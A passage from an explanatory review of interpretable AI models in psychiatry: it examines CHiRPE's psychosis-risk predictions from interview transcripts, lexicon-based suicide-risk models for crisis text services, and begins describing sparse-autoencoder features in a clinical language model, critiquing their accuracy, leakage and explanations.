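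The third list also performed unevenly across hospital sites, with an AUC of 0.93 at one and 0.71 at the other, which had supplied only a quarter of the patients. Giving the sites equal weight raised the lower AUC to 0.80 and left the higher one unchanged. The final overall AUC was 0.91, compared with 0.88 for a model built from a single round of suggested risk factors. The repeated reviews therefore added only a little accuracy, but they also uncovered faults that were not visible in the overall AUC.

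Feng and colleagues tested the models only on past records from one academic medical centre. The kidney dataset was designed so that half its patients had the injury, but in practice 2% to 25% of patients have it after surgery. A hospital would therefore have to recalibrate the models' output before reading it as a patient's risk.

Clinicians can use the finished models without a language model by answering the five or ten questions themselves. A psychiatrist who had spoken to the patient would not attribute her mother's insomnia to her, as a language model reading the notes might. The weights would still be based on a language model's answers from old notes, so the hospital would need to check that they also work with clinicians' answers.

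## Psychosis risk from interview transcripts: the CHiRPE study

Fong and colleagues built CHiRPE to judge from an interview transcript whether a person is at clinical high risk of psychosis. Trained research assistants make the same judgement using the interview, called the PSYCHS, which psychosis researchers use to identify young people at risk. The PSYCHS covers 15 kinds of mild or early psychotic symptom in a fixed order. These kinds, called domains, include suspiciousness, ideas of guilt and hearing voices. CHiRPE takes its concepts from the interview's headings, so its developers started with a usable list, whereas HACHI's developers needed several rounds of review to arrive at one.

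The team had 943 English transcripts of interviews with 581 people aged 12 to 30. The interviews took place at 24 sites as part of an international study, the Accelerating Medicines Partnership Schizophrenia programme. The label was high risk in 83.6% of cases and healthy control in the rest.

### From transcript to bar chart

CHiRPE first divides the transcript into domains by finding where the interviewer asks the interview's standard questions, allowing for some rephrasing. On 50 transcripts that two people had divided by hand, this step had an average precision of 0.87 and recall of 0.88. Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small language model, then rewrites each section as a third-person paragraph and revises it to add anything important it left out. The team trained a BERT model, an older and much smaller kind of language model, to classify each paragraph as high-risk or control. The transcript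 gets whichever label most of its paragraphs received.

To explain a prediction, CHiRPE averages the words' SHAP values within each domain and draws one bar per domain, red if the domain pushes the prediction towards high risk and blue if it pushes it towards control.

The bars do not fully explain the final label, because the vote counts every paragraph equally, however strongly it leans. Suppose seven paragraphs lean heavily towards high risk and eight lean slightly towards control. The vote classifies the person as a control, although the chart has seven long red bars and eight short blue ones. Fong and colleagues do not report how often the chart and the label point to different results.

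Interviewers can also classify someone as high-risk from a single symptom if it is severe and frequent enough, whereas CHiRPE takes a majority vote. That vote should miss people with only one symptom, yet CHiRPE misses few high-risk people. Perhaps high-risk people talk differently from healthy controls throughout the interview, even on topics where they have no notable symptom. If so, a red bar for jealous ideas may reflect general distress more than jealousy.

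A bar also depends on where in the interview a symptom came up. If someone mentions voices while answering a question about unusual thoughts, CHiRPE would credit the voices to "unusual thoughts". In *Evaluating large language models for assessment of psychosis risk*, Zhu, Tashevski and colleagues (2026) had language models score the same 15 domains in the same cohort. In about four of the 15 cases where the models disagreed most with human raters, the participant had discussed a symptom that belonged to another domain.

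### How accurate the predictions were

Calling everyone high-risk would be right for 83.6% of the whole dataset, so an accuracy of "over 90%" is less impressive than it sounds. The percentages that Fong and colleagues report imply a test set of 140 high-risk transcripts and 31 controls, and these counts:

| Classifier | High-risk recognised (of 140) | Controls wrongly flagged (of 31) | Accuracy | AUC |
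|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 129 | 4 | 91.2% | 0.95 |
| ClinicalBERT | 130 | 6 | 90.6% | 0.97 |
| MentalBERT | 138 | 13 | 91.2% | 0.97 |
| Calling everyone high-risk | 140 | 31 | 81.9% | 0.50 |

BERT and MentalBERT are equally accurate, but MentalBERT wrongly flags three times as many healthy people. A clinic choosing between them would have to decide how many false alarms it would accept to avoid missing someone.

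Fong and colleagues emphasise the improvement in ClinicalBERT, a model pretrained on clinical notes. Without the division into domains and the rewriting, its specificity, the share of controls it correctly cleared, was 0.40. With both steps it was 0.81, while recall fell only from 0.96 to 0.93. However, the earlier figures fit a test set of 126 high-risk transcripts and 48 controls, so the two versions seem to have been tested on different transcripts. Labelling everyone high-risk would have been 72.4% accurate on that first set. ClinicalBERT's accuracy exceeded that of this rule by about 8 percentage points without the two steps and 9 with them, so most of its apparent 10-point gain in accuracy came from the change in the test set.

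The gain in specificity is harder to dismiss, because the proportion of controls does not affect it directly. But 25 correct out of 31 is compatible with a true specificity of about 64% to 91%, and repeated interviews with the same people increase the uncertainty somewhat.

Dividing the transcript accounted for nearly all of the gain in accuracy. BERT reached 91.8% with the division alone and 91.2% with the rewriting added. Fong and colleagues credit the rewriting with small but consistent improvements, but these accuracies don't support that. A better reason for rewriting is that a short, tidy paragraph is easier to explain than a rambling transcript. The AUC rose only from 0.94 to 0.95 for BERT and from 0.95 to 0.97 for MentalBERT. Both models could already rank people well from undivided transcripts, so a different cut-off might have removed many of their false alarms.

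The rewriting may also give the classifier a shortcut. Mistral is instructed to cover the interviewer's questions as well as the answers, and interviewers tend to ask more when an answer worries them. In *DAIC-WOZ*, Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues (2024) found such a shortcut in models that detect depression from interviews. Models given the interviewer's prompts focused on the questions about past mental health problems, while models given only the participants' answers used evidence from the whole conversation. The interviewer in that dataset was an animated character with only 191 prompts, according to *When Consistency Becomes Bias* (2026). PSYCHS interviewers can make up follow-up questions, which may reveal more. Fong and colleagues could check for this by removing the interviewer's side from the summaries and retesting the classifier.

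### High risk now and psychosis later

CHiRPE predicts whether a person is currently at high risk of psychosis, not whether they will develop it. Zhu and colleagues explain that the cohort's researchers determined high-risk status with the PSYCHS itself, so the model learns to reproduce the raters' conclusion from the same interview they used. This could save a lot of rating time. However, meta-analyses cited in *Digital health technologies in the accelerating medicines Partnership® Schizophrenia Program* (2026) found that 25–33% of people at clinical high risk have a first episode of psychosis within three years. Even if CHiRPE identified high-risk status perfectly, at least two-thirds of the people it flagged would not develop psychosis in that time.

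Comparing high-risk people with healthy people also makes the task easier than it would be in a clinic. The cohort's controls took no psychiatric medication and had no parent, sibling or child with a psychotic disorder. At a youth mental health service, most people who aren't at high risk of psychosis have another problem, such as depression, and depressed people often feel guilty too. "Ideas of guilt" may therefore separate high-risk people from healthy volunteers but do little to separate them from depressed patients.

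The list of 15 domains would not help a clinician notice this, because it includes neither depression nor anxiety. The transcripts may not help either. In *Using Large Language Models to Measure Symptom Severity Scores in Patients At-Risk*, Chen, Horga and Escola (2026) had OpenAI's o3-mini rate 24 symptoms from interviews in the same cohort. The model's ratings from PSYCHS transcripts agreed with the researchers' about as well as human raters agree with each other, but it underestimated anxiety and depression.

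False alarms also matter more when fewer people are at high risk. In the test set, 96% of the people ClinicalBERT flagged had high-risk status. If only 20 of every 100 people referred to a clinic were at high risk, and the model's recall and specificity stayed the same, it would flag about 19 people correctly and 15 wrongly. Specificity could well be lower, because referred people who are not at high risk would be harder to tell apart from high-risk people than healthy volunteers are. Performance may vary between clinics. Fong and colleagues kept each participant's transcripts together when they divided the data, but they did not hold back whole sites for testing.

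Missing parts of the interview could also make the charts misleading. Zhu and colleagues report that the cohort's transcribers typed up only the first 30 minutes of each recording. In their sample, high-risk participants completed an average of 7.2 domains in those 30 minutes and controls 13.0, because people with more symptoms have more to talk about. The questions about hearing voices are in the ninth domain. Fong and colleagues do not state how much of each interview their transcripts cover. If those transcripts also cover only the first 30 minutes, many high-risk people's charts would contain no evidence about voices, and a clinician could easily assume that the person had denied hearing any.

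### One person's guilt in seven formats

Fong and colleagues illustrate their explanations with a participant who dwells on past mistakes. The 28 experts who rated the seven formats, from 1 ("not interpretable") to 5 ("very interpretable"), were psychiatrists, clinical psychologists and trained research assistants. The descriptions below apply each format to the guilt example:

| Format | What the clinician sees | Mean rating |
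|---|---|---|
| Word plot | Bars for separate words, such as "dwelling" | 2.18 |
| Heatmap | The text with influential words coloured red or blue | 2.50 |
| Symptom bars | A bar for ideas of guilt among bars for other domains | 3.71 |
| Sentence | One sentence about constantly dwelling on past problems | 4.25 |
| Narrative | A short paragraph about rumination and weekly guilt, with a quotation from the participant | 4.08 |
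| Symptom bars and narrative | The chart together with the paragraph | 4.32 |
| Several narratives | The guilt paragraph and similar ones for other domains | 4.21 |

The four formats that contain sentences or paragraphs scored significantly higher than the word plot and the heatmap, and did not differ significantly from each other. A single sentence scored about as well as the chart and narrative together. The symptom bars alone had a higher average than the two word-based formats, but Fong and colleagues do not list these differences as significant. The ratings are therefore much better evidence that clinicians like readable prose than that they like charts of concepts.

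Five experts also rated, on a seven-point scale, how well each format matched their own understanding of symptoms and how clinically intuitive it was. The word plot averaged 2.0 for match and 1.8 for intuitiveness, the symptom bars 4.2 and 4.4, and the bars with a narrative 6.0 and 6.2. The formats ranked in much the same order as before, but five people are too few to support a stronger conclusion.

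The written comments are more useful for designing such a display. Six of the 20 favoured combining graphs with text, and four asked for something shorter, such as bullet points. Three wanted structured tables, and one of them described a table listing each symptom's tenacity, distress, interference and frequency. Such a table would let a clinician check whether the guilt was severe enough to matter, whereas a bar shows only its influence on the model. Another expert could not tell whether the system used the full transcript or only a summary. The classifier used only the summaries, and a clinician needs to know that before trusting its predictions.

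The questionnaire's introduction may have raised the scores for all the formats. In it, respondents read that CHiRPE was over 90% accurate and that this was "very exciting" because the team might no longer need to rate the interview. They were also invited to join the paper as clinical advisors. Since everyone read this before rating the formats, it cannot easily explain the large gap between the word plot and the narratives.

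The respondents did not judge any patients, and high ratings are a poor substitute for a test of those judgments. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) cites experiments by Shymanski and colleagues in which people found explanations with no real content as satisfying as ones they could act on. ClinicalBERT got 16 test transcripts wrong, so Fong and colleagues could test how well clinicians spot those errors with and without the narrative.

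### Evidence that points the other way

When CHiRPE classifies someone as high-risk, the sentence format displays the sentence that most supported that classification. By design, it leaves out sentences that supported classifying the person as a control. If the participant in the guilt example had also said that the feeling began after a friend's funeral and had nearly gone, that remark might have lowered the model's score considerably, but the clinician would not have seen it.

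The narrative has much the same problem. It adds only the sentences immediately before and after the selected one, so it includes the funeral only if the participant mentioned it there. The model that writes the narrative is instructed to describe the symptom and find a quotation that clearly illustrates it. A quotation in which the participant played down the symptom would not meet that instruction.

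The symptom bars take account of opposing evidence but don't show how much there was. If some words in a domain push strongly towards high risk and others push almost as strongly towards control, the bar is short, just like the bar for a domain in which the participant said nothing relevant.

These omissions matter because language models tend to rate ordinary experiences as symptoms. This was the most common problem in the 15 large errors that Zhu and colleagues reviewed, accounting for about eight of them. For example, a model may score someone who is being bullied as suspicious, although mistrust is an understandable response to bullying. A clinician could correct that at once if the display mentioned the bullying. Evidence against illness can also influence a prediction. In *When Symptoms Are Not Enough*, a different team (Zhu, Korhummel and colleagues, 2026) had language models screen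 555 interviews for psychiatric disorders, and protective evidence made the models less likely to give a positive result.

Displaying the strongest sentence on each side would be a simple improvement. The SHAP values for this already exist, so it would require little more than some screen space.

### The model that writes the narrative

Qwen3-4B, another small language model that had no part in the prediction, writes the narrative. It receives a passage and the name of a symptom, and rewrites the passage for a clinician. The prompt that Fong and colleagues publish does not include SHAP values for the other domains or the result of the vote. The narrative therefore only describes the guilt, and the clinician has to infer from the narrative's presence on the screen that guilt mattered to the prediction.

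The published example shows how such descriptions can drift from the participant's own words. The participant says of the regretful thoughts that "it affects little things in life". In the summary given to the classifier, past problems "significantly impact their daily life", and in the narrative, the rumination interferes with daily functioning. Other parts of the interview may justify the stronger wording. But interference with daily life helps determine how severe a symptom is, so a clinician who reads only the narrative could rate the guilt too highly. Including the quotation helps guard against this by letting the reader notice the difference.

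Zhu and colleagues found a similar problem when two experts checked a tenth of the summaries their best model wrote. The summaries were mostly accurate, but 2.7% contained invented details that affected the scores. Usually the model had added that a symptom was distressing or disrupted daily life when the participant had not said so.

Fong and colleagues checked their narratives with an automatic test, which flagged 6.76% of the statements as contradicting the source text. If each narrative contained three statements and errors were independent, about one narrative in five would include a contradiction. The test used a language model, which makes its own mistakes, and it can miss unsupported additions that don't contradict the source. The team also tried three prompts for the earlier summaries and reported that the resulting texts were similar in meaning. They did not report whether the predictions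 stayed the same, which would have been more informative.

A narrative that matches the transcript may still misrepresent the model, so its faithfulness to the model needs a separate test. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) describes such a test for narratives based on SHAP tables. A language model extracts each input's value, rank and direction of effect from the narrative, and software compares them with the original table. CHiRPE's narratives can't be tested this way in their current form because they don't give rank or direction. They could be changed to include, for instance, that guilt raised the score most and that the answers about voices lowered it.

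Such a test is useful because small models often get these claims wrong. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026), which did not study psychiatric predictions, the two smallest models correctly reported the direction of an input's effect only 71–76% of the time. When nothing in the prompt seemed to support an unfavourable prediction, models sometimes invented a reason. The larger models made far fewer errors. Readability and coverage can also be measured separately, as in the clinical system *NEURON* (2026). Its narratives scored 0.807 on criteria meant to reflect human judgement, compared with 0.558 for raw SHAP output, and covered about 94% of the total attribution.

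### Limits and plans

Fong and colleagues acknowledge that they used only English transcripts. They want more participants and suggest trying models other than BERT. They also plan to refine the summaries and charts, include patients' views, and extend the system to depression, mania and anorexia.

The cohort study should also make it possible to test whether CHiRPE can predict later psychosis. It is following participants for two years and recording who develops psychosis, according to *Accelerating Medicines Partnership® Schizophrenia (AMP® SCZ)*. *Sample Ascertainment and Recruitment Sources in the Accelerating Medicines Partnership Schizophrenia Program* reports data collected from 2,040 high-risk people and 652 community controls at 43 sites. Researchers could train a version of CHiRPE on the high-risk group alone and see whether any symptom domain helps predict who becomes psychotic.

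In the March 2026 conference version, Fong and colleagues said their next step was real-world testing at their 24 sites, and they have a prototype interface ready to pilot. They do not appear to have published any results from the sites by early October 2026. Several of the team work at Orygen, an Australian youth mental health institute. In February 2026, Orygen's *Clinical AI* web page listed early identification among its research areas but did not mention CHiRPE or a pilot.

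## Suicide risk in crisis conversations: models built on lists of risk factors

CHiRPE's developers could take their concepts from the headings of a structured interview, but crisis-line conversations have no such structure. People text about whatever is most pressing, and a counsellor has to judge how much danger they are in. Several research groups have therefore listed risk factors for suicide, collected phrases that people use to express each one, and built models around those phrases.

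One such list, the Suicide Risk Lexicon, covers 49 known risk factors, including loneliness, discrimination and direct self-injury. Its developers explain in *Using large language models to create lexicons for interpretable text models* that OpenAI's GPT-4 turbo drafted the lexicon and clinical experts then validated it. The final version has about 60 words and phrases for each factor, according to the Greek news site Dnews. The *Journal of Psychopathology and Clinical Science* published the study in September 2026, according to Michalowski's article for MIT, *Estimating suicide risk from text* (2026).

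### From a message to a score

*Text Psychometrics* (Low, Mair and colleagues, 2026) describes how to use the lexicon in a model. Software counts each risk factor's phrases in a conversation and divides each count by the total number of words. A logistic regression, the kind of formula used in the readmission example above, then learns a weight for each factor.

Take an invented message of 20 words: "I feel so alone tonight. I can't stop worrying about my exams and I don't see things ever getting better." Suppose the lexicon lists "alone" under loneliness, "worrying" under anxiety and "drinking" under substance use. One match in 20 words is a rate of 5 per 100 words. The person then adds five more words, "Dad's been drinking all evening", which lowers the rate for a single match to 4 per 100. With invented weights, a model that estimates the probability of imminent risk would calculate:

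| | Weight | First 20 words | All 25 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | | −2.00 | −2.00 |
| Loneliness | 0.10 | +0.50 | +0.40 |
| Anxiety | 0.06 | +0.30 | +0.24 |
| Hopelessness | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |
| Substance use | 0.20 | 0 | +0.80 |
| Log-odds | | −1.20 | −0.56 |
| Risk | | 23% | 36% |

Mentioning the father's drinking raises his child's estimated risk from 23% to 36%, because the software doesn't distinguish whose drinking it is. A counsellor who sees "substance use: drinking" on the screen can spot the mistake and set that score to 0. The estimate then falls to 20%, below the original 23%, because the five extra words still dilute the mentions of loneliness and anxiety.

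The hopelessness score is also wrong, but nothing on the screen shows this. The software scores "I don't see things ever getting better" as 0 for hopelessness because the phrase isn't in the lexicon. A counsellor can check the phrases the software found, but she has to read the conversation herself to notice one it missed.

This model is a concept bottleneck with a very simple first step. Nobody trains the counting on the outcome, so training cannot cause leakage.

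### How well the lexicon worked

The developers tested the lexicon on about 16,000 conversations from Crisis Text Line, a non-profit whose trained volunteers support people by text message. Michalowski describes three levels of risk, based on the organisation's assessments: not suicidal, suicidal thoughts without imminent risk, and imminent risk. People at imminent risk had a plan for suicide or intended to die within 48 hours.

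The lexicon predicted risk better than LIWC, a widely used word-counting tool whose 117 categories include family, anger and first-person pronouns. LIWC is a weak baseline for this task, since few of its categories correspond to symptoms of mental illness. The lexicon's developers say it performed about as well as "some black-box deep learning models", which suggests that others did better.

Low and colleagues give more detailed figures for a different task, which was to recognise which of 13 issues, such as bullying or suicide, a Crisis Text Line conversation was about. The counsellors had labelled the issues straight after each conversation. The task involves no future event, so it is only indirect evidence about predicting suicide risk. The table gives average results across the 13 issues:

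| Method | Training conversations per issue | AUC | Typical phrases recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIWC | 300 | 0.75 | 74% |
| LIWC | 4,000 | 0.82 | 77% |
| Suicide Risk Lexicon | 300 | 0.80 | 97% |
| Suicide Risk Lexicon | 4,000 | 0.86 | 99% |
| Gemma 2B, a small language model | none | 0.61 | 92% |
| Gemma 7B, a larger version | none | 0.82 | 91% |

The lexicon's advantage over LIWC was modest. Without any training on the task, Gemma 7B did as well as LIWC did with 4,000 training conversations. On a similar task with public Reddit posts, the lexicon reached 0.93 after training and OpenAI's GPT-4o reached 0.91 without any. GPT-4o is now an old model, so a current one might well outperform the lexicon. Low and colleagues recommend large language models unless privacy, cost or the need to inspect the model rules them out, in which case they recommend lexicons.

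### Why low mood can weigh so little

In the lexicon study, active suicidal thoughts and direct self-injury were stronger signs of imminent risk than passive suicidal thoughts and depressed mood. *Cientistas criam IA que identifica sinais de risco de suicídio em mensagens* (Dnews and Exame, 2026) adds that references to lethal means and substance use also weighed heavily. Anxiety, post-traumatic stress and emotional pain weighed less, and depressed mood and fatigue less still.

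A psychiatrist might find this odd, because low mood is among the main reasons to worry about a patient. But a factor can be common among people at imminent risk and still be useless for picking them out. Imagine 1,000 people who text a crisis line with suicidal thoughts, 100 of them at imminent risk:

| | Imminent risk (100 people) | Lesser risk (900 people) | Share of those mentioning it who are at imminent risk |
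|---|---|---|---|
| Mention low mood | 85 | 720 | 11% |
| Mention lethal means | 50 | 90 | 36% |

A mention of low mood raises the estimate only from 10% to 11%, because nearly everyone in both groups mentions it. If the comparison were with people who contacted the line about exam stress, low mood would be far more informative. A small weight is therefore no reason to ignore the symptom. It may be what the person most needs treatment for, and may help predict who develops suicidal thoughts over the coming months.

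A factor's weight also depends on the other factors in the model. People who write about low mood often write about hopelessness and loneliness too, so a model may assign a large weight to one of the three and small weights to the others. Fatigue may have a small weight partly because other symptoms already provide the same information.

In their own study of suicide risk, Low and colleagues got a different ranking. They compared conversations that ended with a call to the emergency services with those of people who had suicidal desire but no plan, means or timeframe. Mentions of lethal means ranked first among the predictors by a wide margin, depressed mood sixth, and active suicidal ideation and planning eighteenth. The low rank of active ideation makes sense, since everyone in both groups had thoughts of suicide. The model may also have detected planning through mentions of lethal means.

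Depressed mood is harder to interpret. Low and colleagues ranked factors by how much each one reduced the model's error, which does not show whether a factor raised or lowered the predicted risk. They describe depressed mood as characteristic of the emergency conversations, but it could have scored just as high if people at lesser risk wrote about it more.

### Labels that contain their predictors

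Mentions of lethal means predicted emergency calls best partly because Crisis Text Line's counsellors ask about means when they assess risk. They ask first about suicidal thoughts, then plans, then access to means, then whether the person intends to act within 48 hours. If the answers are serious, they involve a supervisor, who may call the emergency services. Another reason is that Low and colleagues chose a comparison group in which nobody had reported means.

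Some other leading predictors are also hard to treat as properties of the person. The third most important was how much the texter wrote compared with the counsellor, and the fourth was talk of police and incarceration. A person may mention police because of an arrest years ago, but near the end of a conversation, police may come up because someone is about to send them. In that case, the predictor reflects the very decision the model is meant to predict.

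A fairer test would use only the part of the conversation before the counsellor reaches these questions. Low and colleagues partly did this by giving the model only the first 28, 43 or 64 messages. They report that the model did nearly as well with 64 messages as with the whole conversation, and suggest that it could alert supervisors sooner. However, they describe these cut-offs as quartiles of the number of messages in the training conversations. If so, about three-quarters of those conversations had no more than 64 messages and were included in full, so similar performance is to be expected. Even the 28-message version would have included about a quarter of them in full.

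The accuracy figures are also unclear. The area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises how often the model's alarms are correct as it catches more cases, rose from about 0.52 with 28 messages to 0.62 with all messages. Low and colleagues compare this with a chance level of 0.22, supposedly the share of emergency cases, but in the test set they describe, that share is 9% (206 of 2,358 conversations). If 9% is right, the model did much better relative to chance than they claim.

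The studies of Sahar, an Israeli online crisis service, overlap more obviously. *Predicting suicide risk in real‐time crisis hotline chats* (Grimland, Yeshayahu, Izmaylov and colleagues, 2024) used 17,654 chats, each classified as suicidal or not. Grimland objected that most earlier models ignored psychological theory. The one exception she found used a preliminary lexicon with words such as "useless" and "breakup" but lacked many of the main factors in theories of suicide.

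The Sahar team therefore started from those theories. They wrote phrases for each factor, added wording from established questionnaires and searched 200 chats for more, according to *Predicting imminent suicide risk in a crisis hotline chat using machine learning*, a later study from the same service. The resulting list has over 4,000 phrases in 20 categories, according to *SAGE* (2026), which reuses it. The depression phrases come from the Patient Health Questionnaire, and the phrases about feeling like a burden draw on another standard questionnaire.

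The category for suicidal behaviour draws on the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale, which clinicians use to ask about a wish to die, suicidal thoughts, intent and plans. Sahar's researchers have defined suicide risk as explicit suicidal ideation in the chat. If a user writes that they want to die, that sentence can both determine the label and be the evidence the model uses to predict it. An explanation that lists "suicidal ideation" as the main reason for a high score is then correct but gives a counsellor no new information. This overlap also makes the model look more accurate than it would be with people who hide their intentions, for whom a warning would be most useful.

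The researchers could measure how much this matters by removing the categories about suicide and testing the model again. If it still identified suicidal users from loneliness, burdensomeness and the other remaining categories, that would justify including the theory-based factors.

The Sahar model also uses its lexicon less directly than the counting model does. Grimland's team built the lexicon into the training of SR-BERT, a neural network that works on the text of the chat. The 20 categories are not a bottleneck, because the network can also use other information in the text. A chart of them may reasonably summarise what suicidal users write about, but a counsellor could not rely on it to correct a prediction.

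The Crisis Text Line and Sahar labels record a counsellor's or researcher's judgement of a conversation, or a supervisor's decision to send help, but not what happened afterwards. Researchers can sometimes check predictions based on hospital records against later suicide attempts, but they usually cannot trace a person after an anonymous chat.

### Phrases out of context

A phrase can appear in a conversation without the concept being true of the person who wrote it. These invented examples show what a simple counter would make of them:

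| What the person writes | Concept counted | What is true |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm not hopeless, just worn out" | Hopelessness | The person denies it |
| "I was suicidal when I was 15" | Active suicidal ideation | It happened in the past |
| "My sister is depressed" | Depressed mood | It concerns someone else |
| "This homework is killing me" | Suicidal language | It is a figure of speech |
| "I feel unworthy" | None, if the lexicon has only "worthless" | The person feels worthless |

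Similar mistakes occur with clinical notes. Staff often write "denies suicidal thoughts", and a program that counts words could score this cautious record-keeping as risk. *Using General-purpose Sentiment Lexicons for Suicide Risk Assessment in Electronic Health Records* points out that "low" is bad news when it describes a patient's mood but good news when it describes their risk. The general-purpose lexicons in that study also gave no positive or negative value to "overdose", "alcohol" or "plan".

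Low and colleagues consider flagging someone who writes about past suicidal thoughts or another person's suicide a fairly reasonable error, compared with flagging text unrelated to mental health. That is fair for a tool that decides which conversations a person should read first, but less so for an explanation. Although a past crisis does matter to a patient's risk, a counsellor who reads "active suicidal ideation" will think that it is happening now.

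Figures of speech are a particular problem with teenagers. For *Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents*, researchers read all 8,247 entries from one group that a lexicon had flagged, partly to separate real suicidal thoughts from jokes and exaggeration. A lexicon that includes teenagers' slang and emojis can catch most suicide-related language, but *In their own words* acknowledges that it cannot tell a joke from active intent. People contact a crisis line for help, so they may joke less there, and error rates from phone entries would not carry over directly.

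Low and colleagues partly address the problem of missed phrases with a method they call construct-text similarity. Software splits the text into clauses, then converts each clause and each of the lexicon's most typical phrases into a list of numbers, so that similar meanings get similar numbers. The concept score is the highest similarity between any clause in the conversation and any of those phrases. "I feel unworthy" would then score high for worthlessness, although "unworthy" is not in the lexicon.

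This method still takes little account of context. "I'm not lonely" may well score close to "I'm lonely" because both are about loneliness. Because the method takes the highest value, a single clause determines the score, and one passing remark can count as much as an hour of messages on the same subject. But the software could help a reviewer by displaying that clause, which would take a few seconds to check.

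Neural networks that process whole sentences usually handle negation ("not") and references to other people ("my sister") better, but they don't show the counsellor which words were counted and how each was weighted. Low and colleagues warn that a language model's explanation of its own answer may be plausible without being faithful to how the model reached it. One could use a language model to rule out flagged phrases that don't indicate risk in context, then weight the remaining phrases with a simple formula. The counsellor could still check those phrases and their weights, but she would also have to trust the language model's decisions about which phrases to keep.

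Displaying the phrases matters even when the software reads them correctly. Low and colleagues note that "cut" is weaker evidence of borderline personality disorder than "BPD", and that several concepts can share a phrase. One ambiguous word can therefore raise three bars on a chart and make the person seem to have three problems. Low and colleagues did not test whether counsellors who see the phrases notice such mistakes.

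### Whether a score measures its concept

Before psychologists use an anxiety questionnaire, they usually check that it covers the main symptoms, gives stable results and doesn't simply measure depression. Low and colleagues argue that researchers rarely check scores taken from text as thoroughly. Most studies only test whether the score predicts labels that people assigned, which can hide large gaps. For example, a model that recognises conversations about eating problems may do well overall even if it misses the word "anorexia", because the word is rare in the test data.

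To test for such gaps, the researchers propose having clinicians choose phrases that obviously express a concept, then counting how many a model recognises. One version of construct-text similarity compared conversations with a single typical phrase for each issue. Its AUC was 0.82, as good as LIWC's, but it recognised only 51% of the obvious phrases, so a counsellor relying on it would have found its explanations incomplete.

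The test is useful, but a high score can be misleading. The phrases came from the Suicide Risk Lexicon itself, so the lexicon's 99% is close to guaranteed. If GPT-4 turbo and the clinicians both overlooked a common way of expressing loneliness, it would be missing from both the lexicon and the test. The percentage also ignores false positives. Gemma 2B recognised 92% of the phrases although its AUC was a poor 0.61, and a model that detects concepts too readily would produce this pattern. Ruling that out would require reporting how often phrases for one concept raise the scores for others.

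To check their lexicon, the Sahar researchers had two experts in suicidology sort sentences from 50 chats into its categories, with a kappa of 0.811, which is strong agreement. In another 50 chats, the experts rated the phrases' relevance to their categories at 4.14 out of 5 on average. This is good evidence that the categories make sense to specialists, but it doesn't establish how often the software is right about a person when it finds a phrase in a new chat they wrote.

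Low and colleagues also describe a more demanding test, in which researchers would randomly assign people to a relaxing task or one that makes them anxious, and then ask them to write about how they feel. A valid anxiety score should be lower after the relaxing task. Researchers could not ethically induce suicidal thoughts, but the test would work for anxiety and perhaps fatigue. Low and colleagues did not run such an experiment, and they say that neither of their studies was meant to validate a model fully.

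A score that validly measures whether a concept is present may still be a poor measure of its severity. "I am sad" can come from someone who has had a bad day or someone who has not got out of bed for a week. A counsellor can ask a follow-up question, but software that processes a finished conversation has only the transcript. Dividing by the length of the conversation also distorts the score, since a talkative person scores lower for the same number of mentions.

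### The same score in different groups

A score based on words depends on how readily people express distress in those words. Low and colleagues note that in some cultures people describe depression through bodily complaints or hint at it. A model trained on Western social media may miss these expressions of depression.

Suppose that half the people in each of two groups are depressed. In group A, 80% of depressed people use words that the lexicon lists under depressed mood. In group B, only 40% do, and the rest write about headaches and poor appetite. For simplicity, assume that people who aren't depressed never use the listed words. Of 100 people in group A, 60 score zero, and 10 of those 60 (17%) are depressed. Of 100 people in group B, 80 score zero, and 30 of those 80 (38%) are depressed. Someone who scores zero is therefore more than twice as likely to be depressed in group B as in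 group A, although the screen shows the same score.

Adding phrases about headaches would help group B but could raise false alarms in group A, where a headache may not indicate suicide risk. Separate lexicons or weights for each group might work better if researchers have enough data from both. Among Crisis Text Line's users, 76% are under 25 and 79% are female. A model trained on their conversations has relatively little data from older men, and its overall accuracy would barely change if it did badly for them.

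The lexicon's scores also depend on what counsellors ask. A person who is never asked about means of suicide may never mention them, and would then get the same zero as someone who was asked and said no. *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (2026) uses records that keep these cases separate. Operators mark each of five kinds of suicidal thinking as present or absent, and have separate codes for questions they did not ask and questions the caller did not answer. A display for counsellors could likewise leave a concept blank when nobody has raised it, and show a zero only when the person has denied it.

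The Sahar researchers have compared users by gender and age, and such comparisons face both problems. If loneliness predicted suicide risk more strongly among men than among women, it might be because loneliness is more dangerous for men. But men might mention loneliness only when it is severe, or counsellors might ask women about it more routinely, so that more women with mild loneliness mention it. These explanations would call for different responses from a counsellor, and researchers cannot distinguish them from the weights alone. Researchers could ask users to fill in a loneliness questionnaire, then compare the text scores of men and women who gave the same answers. If the men's scores were lower, the lexicon would be measuring their loneliness differently.

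Language also changes within a group. *Keyphrase Generative Representation of Youth Crisis Conversations Beyond Static Taxonomies* (Badawi, Aitken and colleagues, 2026) analysed 703,975 conversations from Kids Help Phone, a Canadian service, and found that young people increasingly describe distress in ways that fixed labels do not fit. Some people also disguise words to get past filters, for instance by replacing letters with numbers. If nobody updates a lexicon, it will gradually give lower scores to teenagers who are just as distressed as earlier ones, and a counsellor could easily mistake the decline for an improvement.

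## An "anxiety" feature inside a hospital language model

The developers of the crisis-line models chose their concepts before making any predictions. In *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, Mu and Chen (2026) instead searched for concepts in the internal activity of models that process hospital discharge notes. One feature they found, labeled "anxiety", raises the predicted risk.

The model predicts whether patients who had been in intensive care will die within 30 days of leaving hospital, which is not a psychiatric outcome. But the same method could display an "anxiety" bar for a model that predicts psychiatric readmission, and a clinician would have the same trouble working out what the bar meant.

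### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

A language model such as ClinicalBERT splits a note into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of several hundred numbers. Each layer recalculates the lists using the surrounding text, so "anxiety" gets different numbers in "no anxiety today" and "sertraline for anxiety". Individual numbers are hard to interpret because each tends to respond to many unrelated things.

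A sparse autoencoder rewrites a token's list, $h$, using a large dictionary of features called latents. Its first half, the encoder, calculates how strongly each latent is active and sets all but the strongest few to zero. Its second half, the decoder, stores a fixed list of numbers for each latent, called the latent's direction. It multiplies each direction by the latent's strength and adds up the results to get $\hat{h}$, an approximate copy of $h$. Training adjusts both halves to minimise this sum over all tokens:

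$$\sum_t \lVert h_t - \hat{h}_t \rVert^2 + \lambda\,\Omega(z)$$

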